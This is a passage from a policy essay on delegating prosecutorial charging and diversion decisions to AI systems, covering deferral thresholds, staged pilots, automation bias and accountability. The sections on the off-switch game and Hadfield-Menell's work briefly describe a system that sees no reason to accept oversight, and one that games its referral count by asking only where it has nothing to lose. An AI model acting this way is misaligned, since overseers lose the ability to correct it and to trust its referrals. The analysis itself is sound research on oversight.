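The system refers the last case even though it is 90 percent sure that a charge is right, because the loss assigned to a wrongful charge is so large. With these numbers, it would divert on its own whenever it was more than about 67 percent sure that diversion was right, but charge only above about 90 percent. The district attorney could change both thresholds by changing the losses, which are a policy choice that data cannot settle.

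The calculation assumes that the office has a standard. Suppose that it doesn't, and that 60 percent of its prosecutors would divert a certain kind of case while 40 percent would charge it. If a mistake means disagreeing with a randomly chosen colleague, a system that always diverts is wrong 40 percent of the time. Prosecutors who follow their own views are wrong 48 percent of the time on average (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). By the formula, the system should never refer these cases, even if asking took no time or effort, yet these are the cases for which somebody with authority most needs to choose a rule.

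The system's confidence score can also be misleading. A score of 60 percent may mean that prosecutors are split, or that the system has seen too few similar files. Asking a prosecutor helps when there are too few files, but when prosecutors are split it only adds one more vote. Developers can also hide a split by mistake. Suppose prosecutors generally favor diversion 60–40 in a certain kind of case. If developers label each file with the majority view of 25 prosecutors, the label will be "divert" about 85 percent of the time, and the system will learn to give such cases a score of about 85 percent instead of 60.

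An office can avoid this by having several prosecutors decide a sample of files independently and keeping all their votes. The system can then estimate how divided prosecutors would be on a new file and, separately, how unfamiliar the file is. It can send unfamiliar files to a line prosecutor and divisive ones to the district attorney, who can settle the whole category at once.

### Uncertainty about the goal as a reason to ask

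The deferral formula treats asking a person as a penalty, but in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced in 2016, asking is part of how the system pursues its goal. A person and a system work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The system starts with several possible rewards and a probability for each, then updates those probabilities as the person acts, corrects it or answers a question. The person also has a reason to teach the system. For example, a prosecutor might spend ten minutes explaining one borderline file instead of closing three easy ones, because her explanation will improve hundreds of later decisions.

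A related model, the off-switch game, shows why such a system would accept oversight. Suppose the system is about to recommend a charge and estimates an 80 percent chance that the charge is worth 5 to the district attorney and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking her is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10, or 2, on average. If the system lets her block bad charges and she never makes a mistake, she prevents the loss and the average rises to 0.8 × 5, or 4. The system therefore gains 2 by asking, not counting the time she spends on the review.

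That gain shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she blocks or allows the wrong charge a third of the time, asking is worth exactly as much as going ahead. The gain also disappears if the system is certain that the charge is good, because the system then has no reason to ask her, even if its goal is wrong and the charge is bad.

Prosecutors' offices don't fit the model's main assumption very well. A district attorney may not have decided how she feels about repeat thefts of baby formula until someone asks her, so she has no settled reward for the system to discover. Two supervisors may also disagree, and the system would need to know whose answer counts.

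Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might one day be a sign that its goals match people's, since a badly aligned system loses more from interference. They add that the number of questions would be a poor measure, because a system could ask often about matters where it had nothing to lose and not ask about the rest. An office should therefore look at which files the system refers as well as how many.

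### Testing the system against a panel

A vignette study can show how a system behaves before it handles any real cases. The system and a panel of prosecutors decide the same invented cases, and the panel doesn't see the system's answers. Pulvino and colleagues' experiment had no such panel.

Suppose 12 prosecutors each decide the same 50 shoplifting cases and all of them agree on 30. If an AI system decides one of those 30 differently, it has probably made a mistake, and somebody should find out why. A system that gets one in ten such cases wrong would have only about a 4 percent chance of matching the prosecutors on all 30. In the other 20 cases, the system's answers show which side of the prosecutors' disagreement it takes. Those answers can't be right or wrong in the same sense, but the district attorney can decide whether she wants the system to take that side.

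A single agreement rate would hide this difference and favour a system that always sides with the majority.

Changing one fact at a time is as useful here as it is for checking a model trained on old files. A system can decide thousands of these variations overnight, far more than the panel of prosecutors could, so researchers would use the system's answers to find the facts that most affect its decisions and then ask the panel about those.

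The Vera study suggests that agreement on invented cases may not carry over to real ones. A system could match the panel on tidy summaries and still do badly with a rambling police report and a missing witness statement, so some test cases should come from real files with the names changed. The panel may also share a bias, in which case a system with a perfect score would have the same bias. An office could check for this by asking other people to judge some of the same cases, such as the judges, defence lawyers, jurors and victims who Bibas says should give prosecutors feedback.

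### Delegating in stages

Utah is trying out a gradual form of delegation in medicine. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
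- Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

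The early stages involve few patients, which limits the harm, but too few to reliably reveal rare dangers. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would be about a 61 percent chance of seeing no such harm among the first 100 patients, and about an 8 percent chance among the first 500. The company chose acne partly because treating it carries little risk, which makes these odds easier to accept.

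Introducing an AI system in stages doesn't end arguments about safety either. Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each such pilot a controlled test and notes that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

A prosecutor's office could copy the stages for first-time shoplifting. Two prosecutors would decide the first 100 cases before seeing the system's recommendation, so that it couldn't influence them. In the second stage, the system would divert suspects by itself, and a prosecutor would review each decision within a week. Reviewing decisions afterward works better for diversion than for charging. The office can usually still charge someone it diverted by mistake, but dropping a charge doesn't restore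 a job the suspect lost because of it. Charging decisions should probably stay in the first stage much longer, perhaps permanently.

### What would replace the medical outcome?

A prosecutor's office can measure several partial results, but it has no single result to judge its work by, as doctors do when they can see whether a patient's skin clears up.

The office can check its answers to "Can I prove the case?" by counting charges that judges dismiss for lack of evidence. It can use disagreement between prosecutors to estimate how charging affects future crime. In *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2023), Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey studied people accused of nonviolent misdemeanours in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, whose cases had gone more or less by chance to lenient or strict prosecutors. Not prosecuting defendants in borderline cases reduced their likelihood of a new criminal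 complaint within two years by 53 percent. This is about as close as charging comes to having a measurable outcome like those in medicine. But the figure is an average, so it can't show whether diversion was right for any one person, and it doesn't measure how much punishment matters for its own sake or what the store is owed.

The office can also define its own serious adverse events, such as charging the wrong person or jailing someone on a charge that no evidence supported. These should be rare, so even a good record over 500 cases would be weak evidence that the system avoids them. Northern County's 46,000 misdemeanours a year would include 230 such events if they happened once in 200 cases.

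Agreement with prosecutors is the easiest measure to collect, and the only one available soon after a decision. St George's program passed this test. But if an office relied on agreement alone, nothing would show when its prosecutors were wrong. In Utah, agreement with physicians is one of several safeguards, and patients' health can show when the physicians themselves were wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a further problem, which economists found in how employers pay people. If an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers neglect the rest, as when teachers with a bonus for test scores stop teaching creative problem-solving. A charging system that developers reward for convictions or speed may likewise do worse on the parts of its job that are harder to measure. It can be better to reward the measurable part less, or not at all. For instance, an office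 could publish conviction rates without training the system to raise them.

The district attorney could check answers to "Should I prove the case?" more directly by reading a random sample of decisions each month, without knowing whether a person or the system made them, and marking the ones she would not defend in public. Her marks would be partly subjective, but in most American states the discretion is legally hers, and voters can remove her if they dislike how she uses it.

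### Matching the method to the criterion

The four situations behind unwritten discretion call for different combinations of these methods.

| Situation | Main method | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded criterion | Written rule with its reason, and precedents for forgotten exceptions | Cases on which the panel is unanimous |
| Concealed criterion | Decision by someone with authority, then a rule or an outer limit | Changing one suspect fact at a time |
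| Tacit criterion | Precedents and corrections, with deferral for unfamiliar files | Cases that no written rule covers but the panel agrees on |
| Noise | A policy choice by the district attorney, then a written rule | Checking that like cases now get like outcomes |

Deferring to a person works best for tacit criteria, because the person who receives the file can apply criteria she can't explain. Deferral doesn't reduce noise unless the file goes to someone who can set a rule for everybody. It can be harmful when a criterion is concealed, since the system would send the awkward files back to the people who are hiding their reasons. Precedents have a similar problem, because a system that follows a decision made for a concealed reason will keep applying that reason while citing a different one.

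An office usually won't know at the start which situation it faces. It could first ask supervisors for their rules and write them down, then give a panel the cases those rules don't settle. If the panel agrees, the members can discuss the cases until they find the missing rule or conclude that they can't state it. If the panel splits, the district attorney chooses. This procedure can miss concealed criteria, because panel members who share a secret will also agree. To find those, the office needs an outsider to compare the written rules with the decisions.

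## Who answers for a discretionary decision made by a machine?

If an outsider compares an office's rules with its decisions and finds a decision that nobody can justify, somebody has to answer for it. A human prosecutor may have to answer to voters, a supervisor, a disciplinary body or a judge. But all of them have trouble holding prosecutors to account for deciding not to bring charges, even when no machine was involved.

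### How prosecutors answer for a declination now

A charge opens a public court file, and the defendant has strong reason to challenge it, whereas prosecutors who decline to charge usually just make a short entry in their office's own records, and the suspect is unlikely to object.

Judges can do little about a prosecutor's discretionary decisions. Green (2019), in *Prosecutorial Discretion*, explains that federal courts and most state courts have no authority to review these decisions for abuse of discretion. Some state judges can refuse to let a prosecutor drop a charge she has already filed, but a case she declined never comes before them. Professional rules forbid her to charge without probable cause, but they don't specify when she should decline a case she could prove.

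Supervisors are closer to the decision, but Green points out that a line prosecutor who decides alone may never have to explain herself, and one who needs approval may leave out part of her thinking. Voters know least, because prosecutors generally have no legal duty to disclose decisions not to charge (Roth, 2020, *Prosecutorial Declination Statements*). In 2015 the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, declined to charge the film producer Harvey Weinstein with sexual assault and did not announce the decision. New York's governor later asked the state attorney general to investigate. Green observes that the public still did not know what the prosecutors had known, or whether they would have doubted the evidence so readily if the suspect had been less powerful.

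Green wants the public to question doubtful practices anyway and to hold a poor answer against the prosecutor. Such questioning should work better for general practices than for single decisions, since a prosecutor can nearly always point to some difference between two cases.

Roth considers when prosecutors should explain a decision not to prosecute. An explanation can let a victim know that the matter is closed, allow people to compare similar cases, and preserve facts that no trial will bring out. It can also damage the reputation of someone who will never get a trial to clear his name. Roth therefore recommends that offices keep explanations private by default, sometimes publish a brief one, and rarely publish a detailed one. Offices can also publish statistics, or case summaries without names. Under this approach, the young woman with the jacket might get a private note, and the town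 would learn how many first-time theft cases the office had diverted.

An AI system could draft an explanation for every file, which would weaken one of Roth's objections, that explanations take up prosecutors' time. But the explanation might have little to do with how the system reached its recommendation, just as the shoppers' reasons had little to do with why they chose their stockings. A log is a better safeguard. Pizarro Zúñiga would have offices record at least the input data, the model version, the output, the human review and the final decision. An investigator with access to the old model could then run the same file again, whereas nobody can recreate a prosecutor's past state of mind.

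### What officials do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. People may act on bad advice, or miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. A prosecutor who relies on a poor AI-written memo could do both, by accepting its recommendation to charge and overlooking an unlawful search it never mentions. Pulvino and colleagues worry that many prosecutors will use such tools to spend less time on each case, and careful checking would use up the time they hoped to save.

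In the early 2000s, Virginia judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies began to receive a score that predicted reoffending. A low enough score came with a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison, but the judge could ignore it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who differed little except in the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

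The advice affected judges' decisions, but fewer than half of the offenders it recommended for diversion were diverted. Judges departed from it most systematically in how they treated age. The formula counted youth as a sign of risk, because young people reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. The judges kept applying their own criterion even though the formula contradicted it.

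In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The earlier version found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Another study, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. It found markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders, but judges still appeared to discriminate against black offenders.

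Prosecutors might defer more than these judges did. A judge hears lawyers from both sides and announces the sentence in public, while a prosecutor may read a memo alone. A judge who receives a risk score also still has to assess the facts, while a prosecutor who reads a memo gets facts that have already been selected for her. The Virginia studies can't show how much either difference matters.

For sex offenders, Virginia used a different score that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences fell overall. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers hypothesize that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. A prosecutor who declines a case takes a similar risk, so a machine's recommendation might make her more willing to show mercy, and it would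 also let her say afterwards that the machine had advised it.

### Does a signature keep a person responsible?

Having a prosecutor sign every decision may be a weak safeguard, because American prosecutors have already put their names to decisions that other people made, with poor results. Hundreds of elected prosecutors let private debt collectors use official letterhead to threaten people whose cheques had bounced. One letter Green describes, about a cheque for $18.55, warned of up to five years in prison and demanded $223.55 within ten days. Prosecutors called this diversion, and their offices took a share of the fees. Writing a bad cheque is a crime only if the writer knew the money was not there, yet prosecutors apparently did not investigate before the letters went out.

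In 2014 the American Bar Association's ethics committee said it was deceitful for a prosecutor to let a debt collector threaten prosecution on her office's letterhead unless she had first reviewed the file and found that a crime had occurred and that prosecution was warranted. Green also mentions an Indiana prosecutor sanctioned by the state's highest court in 2012 for letting a victim decide whether to accept a plea bargain. Neither decision concerned software, and a debt collector has a stronger interest in the outcome than a software company does. But both rest on the premise that a prosecutor's name stands for her own judgement, and signing a software recommendation she has not checked would mislead people in much the same way.

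An office can measure how often its prosecutors catch an AI system's mistakes before signing off on them. Suppose a supervisor plants 50 plainly wrong recommendations among the real ones, and prosecutors approve 30 before she withdraws them, which means they caught 40 percent. If the system makes 500 similar mistakes in a year, prosecutors will sign off on about 300. This estimate depends on the planted mistakes being about as easy to spot as the real ones, but the office learns far more from it than from a policy stating that a human reviews every case.

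Even a careful reviewer can answer only for what she could have noticed. She can see that a memo ignores an unlawful search, but she can't tell from one file that the model leans towards charging. Pulvino and colleagues note that such defaults appear only in tests across thousands of outputs. It would be unfair to blame her for that lean, but the district attorney who bought the system could have tested for it. The company should answer for changes it did not disclose. Pizarro Zúñiga similarly wants offices to name who is responsible at each stage, from design to updates, and to decide in advance when to correct a system or switch it off.

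### Whose criteria would the machine apply?

The democratic objection is that a community elects a prosecutor to set its priorities, and an AI model would replace some of those priorities with a company's. Pulvino and colleagues trace the American practice of electing prosecutors to the mid-nineteenth century, when reformers wanted prosecutors to answer to local people instead of distant governors. Voters can still remove a district attorney whose charging policy they dislike, but that does not change the model her successor uses. The objection applies to both political sides, since a prosecutor who promised leniency may get a tool that leans towards charging, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with the police reports, and one who promised severity may find another tool too lenient.

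In *Progressive Algorithms*, Ravid and Haim (2022) describe a related conflict between two approaches meant to make criminal justice fairer. Reform-minded prosecutors rely on human discretion, while prediction algorithms are supposed to limit it. Ravid and Haim would keep some of the technology but give priority to accountability, transparency and public participation.

Elections are a weaker check than the objection implies. Ravid and Haim mention years of low turnout and unopposed candidates in these races. People also disagree about which voters count. Fissell (2025), in *Categorial Declinations & Democracy*, observes that when a prosecutor stops charging a whole class of offence, both sides appeal to democracy, one citing the legislature and the other the local electorate. Still, a software company has no mandate from either the legislature or the local electorate.

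The best reply to the objection is that a machine's criteria are easier to examine than a lawyer's. Suppose a line prosecutor charges half of the 100 first-time thefts she handles in a year. Her underlying charging rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and she may have received unusual cases. With 10,000 test files, an office could estimate a system's rate to within about one point. It could also rerun the same files after every update. If 400 of them switched from diversion to a charge, the district attorney could read those files and reject the update before it affected anyone. An office could not test a staff lawyer this way, because she could not write thousands of memos on the same 20 police reports and would remember her earlier answers if she tried.

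This reply holds only if the office has permission to run the tests and can keep the old version if it dislikes the new one. Pizarro Zúñiga warns that an office that buys a tool it cannot audit limits its own ability to correct or justify the decisions the tool influences. Even with testing, if the district attorney keeps the results to herself, voters know no more about the machine's criteria than they knew about her staff's.

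### Many separate mistakes or one repeated mistake

Suppose 100 prosecutors each decide 100 first-time theft cases, and each decision has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. They will make about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose one system decides all 10,000. There is a 10 percent chance that it has misread the diversion rule and gets every case wrong. Otherwise, it gets every case right. The average is still 1,000 mistakes, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

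Prosecutors' mistakes are easier to notice than an AI system's, because a shoplifter's lawyer can point to a similar client who got diversion last month. When one system makes the same mistake everywhere, similar cases still get similar outcomes, so the mistake looks like fair treatment.

A second opinion also helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of problems independently, both will miss only 1 percent, but if they rely on the same model, both may miss nearly 10 percent. This could happen even when the second reviewer is the defence lawyer. GPT-3.5 Turbo also usually predicted charges when the user was on the defence side, so a defence lawyer using the same tool as the prosecutor might tell a client to expect charges that the lawyer could have argued against.

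Uniform decisions would also make it harder to learn which policy works. The Suffolk County study of misdemeanours could estimate the effect of non-prosecution only because lenient and strict prosecutors had handled similar cases.

A single system is much easier to correct, though. An office can fix one instruction in a day and use the system's log to find every defendant the mistake affected, while 100 prosecutors need retraining and some will ignore it. Human mistakes are not fully independent either, because prosecutors in the same unit learn norms from each other.

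### Who can refuse an order?

A chief prosecutor needs other people to carry out her decisions, and they can refuse. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, resigned after refusing an order to drop the case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Sassoon believed the Justice Department wanted Adams's help with immigration policy. Emil Bove, the official who gave the order, said the charges themselves were politically motivated. In *Under Political Pressure*, Green and Roiphe (2025) argue that a prosecutor's client is the public, so she must refuse an order to break the law or serve partisan ends, even if she has to resign.

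Prosecutors who refuse an order do not always stop it. According to Justice Connection's *The Federal Prosecutor's Decision Not to Charge*, news outlets reported that prosecutors told the new U.S. attorney, Lindsey Halligan, in a memo that they lacked the evidence to charge James Comey, the former FBI director. She took the case to a grand jury days later. But refusal can at least reveal the reasons. Sassoon's and Bove's letters became public, and few decisions to drop a case leave such a detailed record.

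A chief prosecutor who used an AI system to draft documents would need fewer people to agree. The system might flag a problem or decline to write a motion, but she could change its instructions or buy a different one, and probably nobody outside the office would hear about it.

The same independence lets staff defeat a policy that voters chose. George Gascón became Los Angeles County's district attorney in December 2020 and told his roughly 1,000 prosecutors to stop seeking sentencing enhancements, which add years for things like using a gun. The policy required them to tell judges that dropping existing enhancements was in the interest of justice. "I don't believe that," veteran prosecutor Richard Ceballos told LAist. The line prosecutors' union sued Gascón, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s a showdown’* (2021). Levenson (2023) uses the episode to argue that orders from above fail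 unless courtroom prosecutors support them. Voters removed Gascón in 2024, so they did eventually judge a policy that some of his staff had resisted.

An AI system could have applied Gascón's policy from the first day, but that would not have removed all the resistance. *Disruption in the court community* (Bowman, 2025), which drew on 43 interviews with prosecutors and staff in two offices with progressive leaders, found that other people in the courts resisted too, especially judges, who began to use powers they had previously left unused.

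Sassoon and Ceballos objected for similar reasons, since each would have had to present a court with a position they did not believe. On Green and Roiphe's view, elected leaders may set general policy but may not bring partisan aims into a charging decision. People will often disagree about whether an order sets policy or serves partisan aims, as Sassoon and Bove did. An office could partly avoid the problem by letting the system apply published policies immediately but requiring a named prosecutor to agree to any instruction about a particular person.

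### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and regulates systems according to their risk. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that help a person assess whether a suspect was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts.

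The Act's list of high-risk systems includes law enforcement tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence or assess the risk of reoffending. It also includes tools that help judicial authorities apply the law to facts. The list does not name charging recommendations. The Act treats authorities that prosecute crimes as law enforcement, so a tool that scored the shoplifter's risk of reoffending would be high-risk. A tool that only checked her file against a written diversion rule is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on whether her country's prosecutors count as a judicial authority.

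High-risk systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, and the Act requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias. A person significantly affected by a decision made using such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, so an office should check which date the amended text gives. A 2016 EU directive on data in criminal justice also prohibits harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless national or EU law authorises them and provides safeguards, including human intervention.

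Prosecutors in the Americas have less specific law to follow. Pizarro Zúñiga notes in a set of non-binding guidelines that no comprehensive framework governs AI in prosecutors' offices, and recommends that offices tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them and publish the results of pilot tests. California's race-blind charging law is binding, but it covers what prosecutors read first and doesn't address whether software may recommend a charge.

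The American Bar Association advises lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of an AI tool's benefits and risks. Pulvino and colleagues think this should include knowing which way the tool leans. They also suggest that a July 2025 presidential order requiring neutrality in AI that the federal government buys could apply to a tool that consistently favours prosecution. The order is about political ideology, so this is a loose reading, and the order probably doesn't cover a county prosecutor who buys her own software.

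### Should charging stay human?

Under Pizarro Zúñiga's guidelines, a human prosecutor should make the decision, with AI only supporting it. This leaves someone who can refuse an order and whom the public can question. The weakness is that a prosecutor who approves every memo in 30 seconds would formally meet this standard, although the guidelines also require human review to be substantive.

Ravid and Haim propose something closer to sharing the work between people and the system. The district attorney would set and publish the criteria, the system would apply them and flag unusual files, and a prosecutor would decide. Whether she really decides would depend on how often she catches the system's mistakes, so the office would have to keep measuring that.

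The argument for delegating minor cases is that they get so little attention now. Prosecutors' power to decline cases is supposed to be a check on the police, but Natapoff found that many offices turn misdemeanour arrests into charges almost automatically. A system that read every file and could only divert or decline would give these cases more scrutiny than they get now, and a person would still make every decision to charge. An office could introduce the system in stages, following Utah's approach to AI prescriptions.

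This arrangement protects suspects better than victims. Someone wrongly charged with shoplifting can fight the case in court, but a store whose complaint the system wrongly dismisses usually has nowhere to appeal. Decisions not to charge are already the hardest for judges and voters to examine. An office that delegated them would need to publish how many cases the system dropped and why, and let the people who reported the crimes ask a prosecutor to reconsider.
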